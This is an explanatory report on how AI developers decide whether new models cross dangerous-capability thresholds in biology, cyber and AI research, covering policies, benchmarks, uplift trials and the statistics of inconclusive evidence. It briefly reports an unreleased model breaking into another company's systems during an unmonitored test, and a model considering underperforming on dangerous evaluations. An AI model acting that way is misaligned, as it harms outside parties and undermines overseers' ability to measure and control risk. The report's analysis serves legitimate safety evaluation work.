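# How AI Developers Decide Whether a New Model Crosses a Capability Threshold

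## Capability thresholds and what follows when a model crosses one

A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy or a law calls for stronger safeguards on an AI model. The leading AI developers publish safety policies based on such thresholds. For every new model, the company that built it usually decides which side of each threshold it falls on. This decision is called the model's classification. Depending on the result, the company may have to add filters against dangerous requests, better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run), delay a release or stop training.

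Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold in biology and chemistry for models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the company's highest cyber threshold as covering a model that can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has an AI research threshold for a model that can fully automate the work of any team at Google devoted to improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. The ability to do AI research counts as a danger because faster AI progress would bring on all the other dangers sooner.

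These descriptions concern a model without its safeguards. Google DeepMind asks what a model could do "absent mitigation measures", and Meta usually tests a model before adding protections. Crossing a threshold therefore means that the product would be dangerous if its protections failed, not that it is dangerous as sold. The developer now has to show that those protections work.

### Compute, capability and risk

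Developers and regulators could instead set a threshold for training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, because more computation has generally produced more capable models. A developer can calculate this figure without testing the model. But compute is only loosely related to danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, pointed out in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that better algorithms can produce high-risk systems with less computation than people once expected. A fixed threshold will then miss some dangerous small models and catch large harmless ones. The Forum would use compute only as a first filter, to identify models that deserve a closer look.

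A risk threshold limits the probability and size of harm, which is what people ultimately care about. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can do so because they have long records of accidents and understand how aircraft fail. Nobody has such records for an AI-assisted epidemic, and estimates of its probability depend on who makes them.

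The Forum found that capability thresholds are the most common type of threshold in developers' policies. The danger from a model depends on what it can do, who tries to misuse it, whether the safeguards hold and how well society can defend itself. A capability threshold covers only what the model can do. This compromise makes it easier to test than a risk estimate, but two models with the same abilities can pose very different risks if one company monitors access to its model and another releases the weights publicly.

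The "risk thresholds" in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* are effectively capability thresholds, which Meta derives from the outcomes it wants to prevent. They include no probabilities. Meta asks whether a model could substantially contribute to a described route to catastrophe, for instance by enabling a small group with little skill to carry out complex biological work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does specify a size of harm (death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage), but it doesn't give a probability either.

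### From the first policies to those now in force

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. It required Anthropic to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, in place when a model reached a given capability level, and to pause if they were not ready. OpenAI's framework followed in December 2023. Google DeepMind's came third, in May 2024, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Meta published its first version in February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies.

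All four of these companies have since rewritten theirs.

| Developer | Newest version | Levels | What a crossing calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Four thresholds: known and novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | The company's own planned safeguards for that threshold; a stricter standard recommended to the whole industry |
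| OpenAI | 2, April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 | High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 2026 | Critical capability levels, and lower "tracked" levels for some dangers | A review of the remaining risk before release; at critical levels also a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable |
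| Meta | 2 | Moderate or lower, high, critical | At high, safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate before release; at critical, conditions on further development too |

Anthropic moved away from the if-then design in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In the version it replaced, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 kept a table of thresholds, but for each one it lists both what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what Anthropic believes the whole industry should do, which it does not promise to do alone. The industry standard is now a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely, rather than a fixed package of safeguards. Every three to six months, Anthropic also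 publishes a risk report that assesses the danger from all its models together, taking safeguards into account, and explains whether the benefits justify it.

Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pause commitment was that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful may take the lead. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance at the research organisation GovAI, describe a second reason. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could lead to very costly safeguards or a pause, so the old policy gave the company a motive not to declare it. Williams and Freund think the loss of the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They add that a footnote in the old policy had already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, so the triggers had been less fixed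 than they looked.

OpenAI's framework keeps more of the original form, requiring OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind treats crossing a threshold as one factor in a wider judgement. It may also consider whether rival models with the same abilities are already on the market with weaker protection.

### The decision, step by step

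Developers start by defining the threshold in words, often long before there is a model to classify. They draw up threat models, which describe who might do what harm and by which steps, and identify the abilities that an AI model would have to supply. Google DeepMind looks for the smallest set of abilities that would make severe harm possible. The resulting definitions rely on words such as "significantly" and "meaningful", which no test measures directly.

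Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has gained enough ability that the earlier conclusion may no longer hold. It also sets alert thresholds, which are test results below the capability threshold that prompt closer study before a model reaches it. Testers use elicitation, giving the model tools and extra computing time to bring out its full ability, because an attacker would do the same. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google DeepMind judges it still far from the capability threshold, the company may move the alert threshold.

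To classify a model, a developer has to infer from its scores what it could do in the hands of a real attacker, and Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". The evidence may show that the model has crossed a threshold, rule that out, or be inconclusive. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. A developer makes a precautionary classification when it treats a model as above a threshold while the evidence is still inconclusive.

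The inference is harder still for AI research. In February, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed its research threshold, as the policy then defined it, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. In November, the company declared that the redefined threshold had been met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the declaration from a stock-market filing. Anthropic based it on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

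Someone at the company then signs off. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily make the final decision on a risk report. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign the level. Google DeepMind mentions only "the appropriate governance function".

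The public mostly learns the result from the developer's system card, a document that accompanies a new model and reports its tests and classifications. Meta calls its equivalent a "preparedness report". Risk reports explain the reasoning in more detail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the case on misaligned models (models with aims their makers did not intend) as eight numbered claims, followed by the case's limitations. Companies may black out passages they consider secret or hazardous.

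Outside review comes last and is the least developed step. Anthropic's policy requires it in only two cases. The first is when a risk report covers a model past the AI-research threshold and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which shares in overseeing the company, asks for it. Williams and Freund describe this arrangement as Anthropic "grading its own homework". The commentary on version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework similarly criticises it for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

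### Missed crossings and false alarms

A developer can misclassify a model in two ways. It can classify the model as below a threshold it has crossed, which is called a missed crossing, or as above a threshold it has not crossed, which is called a false alarm.

A missed crossing mostly harms people outside the company, either the victims of an attack or whoever has to defend against one. A 2026 incident at OpenAI shows this on a small scale, whether or not the model involved had crossed a formal threshold. During a test, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another company, which hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

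A false alarm first disrupts the developer's own work. While Astra's status was open, OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare models for release, and put its largest training run on hold. It also made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which took roughly 20% extra computation. If Astra had turned out to be below the threshold, a false alarm would have caused some of this disruption, but not all of it, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also lists the Hugging Face incident among the reasons for concern. A false alarm also affects customers when a release comes late or a filter refuses a legitimate biologist. By Anthropic's argument, it harms the public too, because a careful developer's delay lets less careful ones set the pace. That may be right, but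 it applies equally to delays after a real crossing, and Anthropic itself saves money by avoiding them.

How the harm is split between a company and society affects when the company has reason to add safeguards. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed, *M* the harm from a missed crossing and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Safeguards are justified when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, when *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). Suppose, for illustration, that a missed crossing does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. Society would then want safeguards once *p* passed 1%. A company that bore all the harm from a false alarm but only a tenth of the harm from a missed crossing would, acting in its own interest, wait until *p* reached about 9%, so it could wait too long even if everyone there were honest.

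The same conflict of interest has existed in export control for decades. Governments require a licence to sell certain goods, software and technical knowledge abroad, chiefly those with military uses. The maker of a chip or a machine tool knows the product best, so it usually decides first which control category the product falls under, a step known as self-classification. The maker also gains from a lenient classification, because a product outside the strict categories can ship without waiting for a licence or risking a refusal, while the harm from a wrong classification falls mainly on others. The comparison is imperfect, partly because a model's abilities are harder to measure than a chip's speed and may stay hidden until someone finds the right way to draw them out. Exporters also classify their products under a regulator that can overrule and punish them, while AI developers began with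 voluntary promises that laws in California, New York and the European Union have only recently started to build on.

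## How a threshold is turned into tests, and what the results can show

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1, described above, covers significant help with known weapons for people with a basic technical background. CB-2 covers new weapons, and a model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a model released to a small group of vetted partners in June, explains that with the help of a model that reaches CB-2, a well-resourced team could take a new agent from design to deployment without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

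Anthropic already treats its strongest models as above CB-1 as a precaution, so the remaining question for each new one is whether it crosses CB-2. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was close to CB-2 but fell short, and called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

### What the wording leaves open

Almost every term in the CB-2 definition needs a stand-in before anyone can test it. The stand-ins below come from Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 and its successor, Mythos 5.1.

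| Term | What testers measure instead | What the stand-in misses |
|---|---|---|
| "functionally substitute" | Experts' ratings of the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4; whether generalist biologists with the model can match specialists | Whether help with one task amounts to replacing a person throughout a weapons programme |
| "scarce human expertise" | The work of plant-disease specialists, and of 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology | Expertise in weapons |
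| "well-resourced team" | Two or three people with access to the model, for 16 hours in one exercise | Months of work, a laboratory and the chance to fail and start again |
| "novel" | Reviewers' opinions on whether an idea goes beyond the published literature | Good ideas that the reviewers fail to recognise |
| "end-to-end" design and deployment | A rating from 0 to 3 of how feasible a written plan looks | Whether the plan would work |
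| "potential for catastrophic harm" | Scenarios that experts consider potentially catastrophic | Any stated number of deaths or amount of damage |

The gap between a plan and a working weapon is probably the most serious of these. Nobody can responsibly build the weapon to see whether the plan works, and Anthropic acknowledges that it could not check in the laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. Its testers therefore use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous one, such as protecting rice from a disease or predicting whether the shell of a gene-therapy virus will assemble. A model could be noticeably better or worse at these tasks than at the dangerous one.

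The definition also assumes that expertise is "currently the primary barrier", which none of the tests examines. If practical laboratory skill matters less than assessors think, they could judge a dangerous model too weak to cause harm. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that assessments relying on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and struggle to write down, may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. Making a known explosive is very different from creating a new pathogen, so the example is more relevant to CB-1 than to CB-2.

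The verb in a threshold can also affect whether a model crosses it. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially uplift weapons development by moderately resourced state programmes. On 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released Mythos 5, it revised its threshold for novel weapons, saying that the new version better tracked the threat it was concerned about. It then found that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances of success, but could not replace most kinds of world-class expert. Mythos 5 fell just short because the revised threshold is about replacing experts. The same finding would have been strong evidence of a crossing if the threshold had been about speeding up expert teams. Anthropic still gave Fable 5, the public version of the same model, new filters that restrict advanced biology, so the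 wording affected the safeguards less than the classification.

### Automated benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. The developer runs the model on the tasks and compares its score with a level chosen in advance, which is often the score of human experts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) notes that such tests are relatively quick to run but often give an incomplete picture of what a model can do.

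For CB-1, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 two long virology tasks, in which a model has to plan how to acquire a pathogen from beginning to end. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91, and Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 as notable. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had scored 0.81 on the first task, so the newer model appeared slightly worse. Anthropic examined the answers and found Mythos 5 wrote more briefly, leaving out small steps that earned marks, so it didn't treat the drop as a real loss of ability. This seems right, but it means somebody has to interpret even an automatic score. On another test, of virology questions with images, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 against an expert average of 0.221.

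One of the CB-2 benchmarks comes from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. The model receives RNA sequences with a measured score for each, but isn't told what the score represents. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that score as high as possible. Dyno had already given 57 people two to three hours to do the task. Mythos 5 had eight attempts, each with two hours of tool use and up to a million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). On average, it beat three quarters of the people at design and nine tenths at prediction.

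*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, gives a price of $50 per million tokens for Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1. At that price, eight attempts at this test would cost at most about $400. Most of the expense is in creating a good task and finding skilled people to compare the model with. Anthropic describes success on the RNA task as "necessary but insufficient" for designing new biological sequences. If so, a poor score would be good evidence that the model has not crossed the threshold, but a high score would do little to show that it has.

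### Red-teaming and uplift trials

In red-teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic asked specialists in biology, chemistry and biological defence to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate them on two scales. The uplift scale runs from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The feasibility scale runs from 0, for fundamental errors in several steps, to 3, for a plan that a motivated expert could carry out without significant changes.

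The biologists' median uplift rating was 2, which means the model saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given an Anthropic model a 4. The chemists' disagreement may reflect how they used the model as much as what it could do, and three people are too few to tell. The *Review* agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably falls below CB-2, but objects that the decision may depend on fewer than ten experts. Adding experts would be slow and expensive, because few people have the right knowledge and each must spend a long time with the model.

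An uplift trial measures the model's contribution more directly, by comparing people who have it with people who don't. In the chemical trial for Mythos 5, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. Outside experts graded their work. Anthropic reported significant uplift over the internet-only group, and participants mostly rated the model's help as moderate. But a control group of three provides little evidence of how well people do without the model. If all three had failed, the true success rate without the model could still have been as high as 63% (the calculation is explained below).

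The biological trial was larger, with five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models. But it was weaker in one respect, because Anthropic describes no comparison group without the model. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but reviewers who tested the plans found at least one critical gap in each.

The strongest piece of evidence that Mythos 5 might have reached CB-2 came from an exercise on a harmless problem. Six biologists, each working with a language-model expert, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three did not. Two of the three generalist teams outscored all the specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Together, the participants spent 192 hours on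 the exercise, not counting grading.

Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. It may have, but no team worked without the model, so the exercise doesn't show how large that advantage was to begin with. And with only six teams, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance if specialism made no difference. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, using five teams, the specialists came out slightly ahead, although the graders still couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart. This reversal isn't good evidence that the newer model helped generalists less.

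The estimates of time saved are even harder to compare. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from the November system card for Mythos 5.2, whose exercises involved viruses that infect bacteria and, separately, rare earths. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 days without the model. The corresponding estimates were 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, an earlier Anthropic model, and 72.5 days for Mythos 5, which is weaker than Mythos 5.2. The tasks were different, so the drop from 72.5 to 15 days doesn't show whether the models improved. A developer could use "days saved" as a threshold only if it kept the task and the graders the same.

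### Comparison with earlier models and staff judgement

The easiest way to classify a model is often to compare it with one that the developer has already classified. The Frontier Model Forum describes two versions of this argument. In the first, the new model is weaker than one that was safe without special safeguards. In the second, the new model is about as capable as one that needed safeguards, and the developer will give it the same ones. If neither argument applies, the developer can test for particular skills that an attacker would lack. Simulating a large part of an attack with human participants takes more work but depends less on assumptions about which skills matter.

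Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says the model does not advance the company's capability frontier. Anthropic may omit expensive work such as uplift trials for models like this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 makes a similar comparison at the frontier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the biological and chemical tests, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold.

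Comparisons like these can become less reliable over a series of models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was near the border, that Mythos 5.1 was modestly more capable, and that Opus 5.5 differed modestly from Mythos 5.1. Mowshowitz considers Mythos 5.2 another modest improvement. Each step is small, but comparing a model with the previous one doesn't show how much of the original margin is left. Any error in the first classification also carries over to later ones.

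Small changes to a test can also affect which model scores higher. Between the two Mythos cards, Anthropic updated the software for its image-based virology questions. Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 under the old version, while Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 under the new one. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, and they probably aren't, but a developer that used this test to rank the two models would have got a different order from each version.

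Staff judgement draws on daily use of the model, test results and experience with older models. It takes little extra work and can account for weaknesses that no benchmark covers, but it is the hardest evidence for an outsider to check. Even numerical estimates from staff need interpretation. In April, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, while the company put the gain in overall research progress at less than twofold.

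Anthropic's decision on CB-2 relied heavily on judgement. It gave less weight to impressive test results because AI models tend to do worse in real use than on well-specified tasks. It had seen this most clearly in software engineering and expected the same in biological research. It also pointed out that getting the best science out of a model still takes scientific skill, experience with language models and repeated attempts. That is a good reason to doubt that a novice could use the model to make a weapon, but it matters less for CB-2, because the well-resourced team in that definition could hire people with those skills.

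### Why ruling out is harder than ruling in

One genuine success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure is ambiguous because the model might succeed on the next attempt or with better tools. When OpenAI tested Astra's cyber capabilities, for example, it at first could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Further tests showed that it had.

Part of the difficulty is statistical. Suppose a model has the same probability *p* of success on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability that it fails *n* times in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A common convention is to reject any value of *p* that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. After 20 straight failures, the highest value not rejected is about 14%, the solution of (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05. A model that failed all 20 attempts might therefore still succeed about one time in seven.

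| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still compatible (95% upper limit) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 299 | 1% |

An attacker can also make more attempts than a tester did. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. The same model has a 36% chance of failing all 20 attempts in a test, so it could easily look harmless.

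The extra attempts help more if the attacker can recognise a success. Someone attacking a computer system can usually see whether an exploit works and try again if it doesn't. Someone with 50 designs for a pathogen would have to make and test them, which takes time, materials and skill. The 92% figure is therefore more worrying for cyberattacks than for biology.

The same arithmetic applies to experts. If ten of them rate a model separately and none gives it a 4, up to 26% of similar experts might still do so. This is only a rough guide, because their ratings are not really independent attempts at the same task, but it suggests that a finding that "no expert tested" gave a 4 is much weaker than it sounds when the panel is small.

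More attempts don't help find the limit of a model's abilities if the tasks are too easy. METR (2026) tried to find that limit for Mythos 5 with 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, including some in AI research. The model solved tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not find the limit. METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the trend across earlier models, mistakes in the model's work and a small amount of information from Anthropic. These are reasonable grounds, but the tests alone did not rule the ability out.

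### Under-elicitation

The upper limit in the table accounts only for chance. If a broken tool makes the model fail every time, 299 failures show nothing about its ability. This is an example of under-elicitation, where a test draws out less than the model can do, so the developer may miss that the model has crossed the threshold.

Refusals are one cause. Safety training teaches a model to refuse requests about weapons, so Anthropic does much of its biological testing on a "helpful-only" version without that training. Anthropic found that even this version of Mythos 5 considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of dangerous tasks, but judged the effect too small to change its conclusions. Whether a model might underperform strategically is a separate problem.

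The helpful-only version may also be worse at scientific work. Red-teamers found that Mythos 5.1 made overly optimistic plans and rarely had new ideas, and Anthropic suspects that these weaknesses are somewhat more pronounced in the helpful-only version they used. Anthropic says the weaknesses are also easy to see in the final model, but accepts that the possible difference modestly reduces its confidence. This difference matters because the weaknesses are among Anthropic's main reasons for placing the model below CB-2.

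In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations "lacked some basic elicitation techniques". Its two examples were best-of-N, which lets the model try several times and keeps the best result, and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before answering. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, and said it had begun to track such gaps systematically. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that testers would not have to rush.

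Its methods in 2026 are much more thorough. Red-teamers generally have a helpful-only model with extended thinking, web search and research tools. In the rice exercise, each biologist worked with someone skilled at using language models. On the RNA task, testers make eight attempts and also run a second version, which gives the model eight earlier reports with their scores and allows 24 hours of tool use and two million tokens. Mythos 5 did better on almost every measure in the second version, so the basic version had not shown everything the model could do.

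The *Review* argues that the basic RNA test still gives the model too few resources. It estimates that the human participants had two to ten times as much. Its own figures suggest a wider gap, since two to three hours of work at $150 to $250 an hour comes to $300 to $750, against $50 for the model's tokens. The *Review* recommends a larger allowance, or a graph of how the score changes as the allowance grows. The graph would be especially useful because readers could see whether the score was still climbing, which would mean the reported score was too low, or had levelled off, which would make them more confident that a larger allowance would add little.

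Mistakes in the test software can have the same effect. While preparing the Mythos 5 tests, Anthropic discovered tool errors that had very slightly affected the scores it had already reported for Opus 4.8, and it published corrected ones.

### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer separate a safe level of ability from a dangerous one. The virology questions with images are far too saturated to rule out CB-1. Mythos 5 scored more than twice the expert average, and later models scored slightly higher or lower than Mythos 5, still far above that average. Anthropic can now use these results to justify keeping its safeguards, but not removing them.

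Tests of AI research ability are even more saturated. Recent models have beaten the best human results on many of the automated tests that Anthropic once used for this threshold. Anthropic therefore did not run them on Mythos 5.1, and relies more on how the model performs in its staff's daily work. When a test saturates, developers tend to rely more on evidence that is harder to measure and check.

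Evaluators can write harder tasks or find a more sensitive way to score the old ones. Anthropic rescored the RNA task and found that recent models differed more clearly in how well they predicted the best 5% of sequences, and in the median quality of their designs, than in its earlier scores. Harder tasks take longer to produce. METR said it would need more of them to put an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities, and the *Review* complains that Anthropic appears to have introduced no new automated CB-2 test since late May.

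Some tests need replacing before they saturate because they measure the wrong thing. In one of Anthropic's CB-1 tests, the model designs DNA fragments meant to assemble into a dangerous virus while evading screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA. Mythos 5.1 met all five marking criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic now doubts that the marks show much about whether a design would work, since the grading can fail valid approaches and pass ones that would not produce a functional virus, and it intends to drop the test. It had also changed the definition of "high concern". On the Mythos 5 card, this level meant evading every screening method for at least one pathogen. The Mythos 5.1 card required success for all ten on every method, so a low level of concern on that card is not directly comparable with the same label on the earlier one.

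Contamination means a model has seen the test questions or answers during training, so its score partly reflects memory. The usual defence is to keep the test material secret. Dyno's RNA sequences are unpublished, and so are the 1,000 virus-shell sequences in its other task. In that second task, models may submit only one set of predictions. Anthropic is therefore highly confident that these tests measure ability on new problems.

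Keeping a test secret does not help if the developer trains its model on very similar tasks. METR found that Mythos 5.1 did remarkably well at one AI-research competition but was below expert level on two tasks that required more judgement. METR thought the company might have optimised the model for problems like those in the competition. If so, the high score would be real but weaker evidence of the model's ability on other tasks.

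Contamination, where a model's training data includes the test answers, usually makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which leads to false alarms. But if a developer compares a new model with an older one, and only the older one was trained on the answers, the new model could look weaker despite being more capable, and the developer might not notice that it has crossed the threshold.

### Alert thresholds

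Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 belongs below CB-2, but wants to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Anthropic sets marks for notable results on individual benchmarks, and its models have passed several of them, including some related to CB-2, but no combination of marks automatically means that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic ruled out a crossing for Mythos 5 because the model's original ideas were weak and its strategic judgement was poor, and neither of these has a numerical limit. Mowshowitz thinks that models will eventually make a sudden jump in usefulness, and doubts that this method will detect it beforehand.

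Google DeepMind partly addresses this problem with alert thresholds, which are lower test scores that prompt closer study. A model can trigger an alert while the evidence is still easy to collect, leaving time for red-teaming or an uplift trial.

The alert has to be far enough below the capability threshold to cover the progress that models make before the developer can respond. Suppose a score of 70 on some test corresponds to the capability threshold, new models gain four points a month, and the developer tests every three months and needs two more months to prepare safeguards. Scores could rise 20 points in those five months, so the alert should be at 50 or lower. If better elicitation might add another ten points, the alert should be at 40.

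The weak point is the choice of 70, because someone has to decide which score corresponds to real danger. That raises the same difficulties as turning the words of a threshold into a test. The rate of progress is also uncertain, and a sudden jump could take a model past both levels between tests. Google DeepMind can move an alert that went off too early, which is sensible when the first estimate was wrong but would also be convenient for a company under pressure to release a model.

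Anthropic's first policy tried to build in a similar margin, a sixfold "scaling buffer" meant to ensure that its tests would give a warning before a larger model became dangerous. In its 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that it had not explicitly designed the tests in one domain to provide this margin. Its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. It considered the risk minimal while abilities grew smoothly, but thought it might need numerical predictions later.

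## How developers classify a model when the evidence is inconclusive

OpenAI treats Astra, the model it released in September 2026, as High in biology as a precaution, because its tests did not settle whether the model had crossed that threshold. The High threshold in biology concerns help for novices with known threats. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places Astra below the higher Critical threshold in biology and chemistry, where it did not reach the alert threshold on any of the four current tests. The card places Astra above the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

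### What the policies require while the question is open

Under OpenAI's framework, automated test results go to the company's Safety Advisory Group. If the model reached none of the alert thresholds, the group may rule out a crossing. If it reached any, the group weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests are, and may ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or an outside evaluation. The framework's list of next steps doesn't include treating the model as above the threshold in the meantime, although the list is open-ended. OpenAI must start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross, before any formal finding. The framework is stricter about the Critical level, requiring extra safeguards during development if a model is forecast to reach it.

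Anthropic's 2025 policy had a simpler default. In May of that year, Anthropic explained that it had to apply the higher safeguards to any model it had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" a threshold. An inconclusive result therefore had the same practical effect as crossing the threshold. Anthropic didn't say how far below was sufficient. When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, the company studies it more closely, which is more like OpenAI's deep dive.

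A deeper investigation is a reasonable response to inconclusive evidence if it ends soon. If the evidence stays inconclusive for a year, the important question is which safeguards the model has in the meantime.

### What the costs imply

A developer that has to choose now can compare the losses the two errors would cause. If a missed crossing would cause a loss of *M* and a false alarm a loss of *F*, then by the earlier calculation the developer should treat the model as above the threshold when the probability of a crossing exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). With *M* = 50 and *F* = 1, the limit is 1/51, or about 2%. A developer that is 95% confident its model has not crossed should still add the safeguards, because the remaining 5% chance is above that limit.

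The classification depends heavily on how many times worse one classification error would be than the other, but not on the absolute harm of either. The table shows how this ratio affects the classification of a model with a 5% probability of having crossed the threshold.

| Missed crossing (*M*) | False alarm (*F*) | Treat as above when *p* exceeds | Decision at *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.2% | Above |
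| 50 | 1 | 2% | Above |
| 50 | 5 | 9% | Below |
| 10 | 1 | 9% | Below |
| 10 | 5 | 33% | Below |

Two honest developers could therefore look at the same test results, agree on *p* and still classify the model differently. One may have filters ready, while the other would have to delay its release for months to build them, so a false alarm would do the second developer more harm. They may also differ on *M*. A company that releases its weights publicly can't take them back when it discovers a mistake, so a missed crossing would probably do more harm than it would at a company that can restrict access later.

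The formula assumes that safeguards prevent all the harm from a crossing. If they prevent only half, the benefit of caution falls to half of *M*, and with the original costs the limit rises from 2% to about 4%. Weak safeguards are less worth having, but a company should not be able to avoid using safeguards by building weak ones.

No developer publishes its values for *p*, *M* or *F*. When a company classifies a model as below a threshold, outsiders can't tell whether it thought that a crossing was very unlikely, that the possible harm was modest, or that the safeguards were expensive.

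Publishing numbers would help, but *p* is itself a judgement. Suppose assessors start with a 30% probability that a model has crossed. They use a test that flags 80% of models that have crossed and 10% of those that haven't. If the test doesn't flag this model, the probability falls to 8.7%. If a second, independent test with the same error rates doesn't flag it either, the probability falls to 2.1%, still just above the limit. Assessors who started at 10% would be at about 0.5% after the same two results. The two groups would make opposite decisions because of what they believed before testing. Real tests also share weaknesses, such as poor elicitation, so a second negative result usually lowers the probability less than in this example.

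Another objection is that constant false alarms weaken a policy. Of the models with a 2% probability of having crossed the threshold, 49 in 50 have not. If most of the filters customers encounter turn out to be unnecessary, they may move to a rival with fewer filters, and the company's own staff may stop taking its classifications seriously. Each false alarm then does more harm than interrupting work, because it also makes the next justified warning less credible. This is a good reason to estimate *F* realistically and to use lighter safeguards when the probability is low, but a weaker reason to wait for proof.

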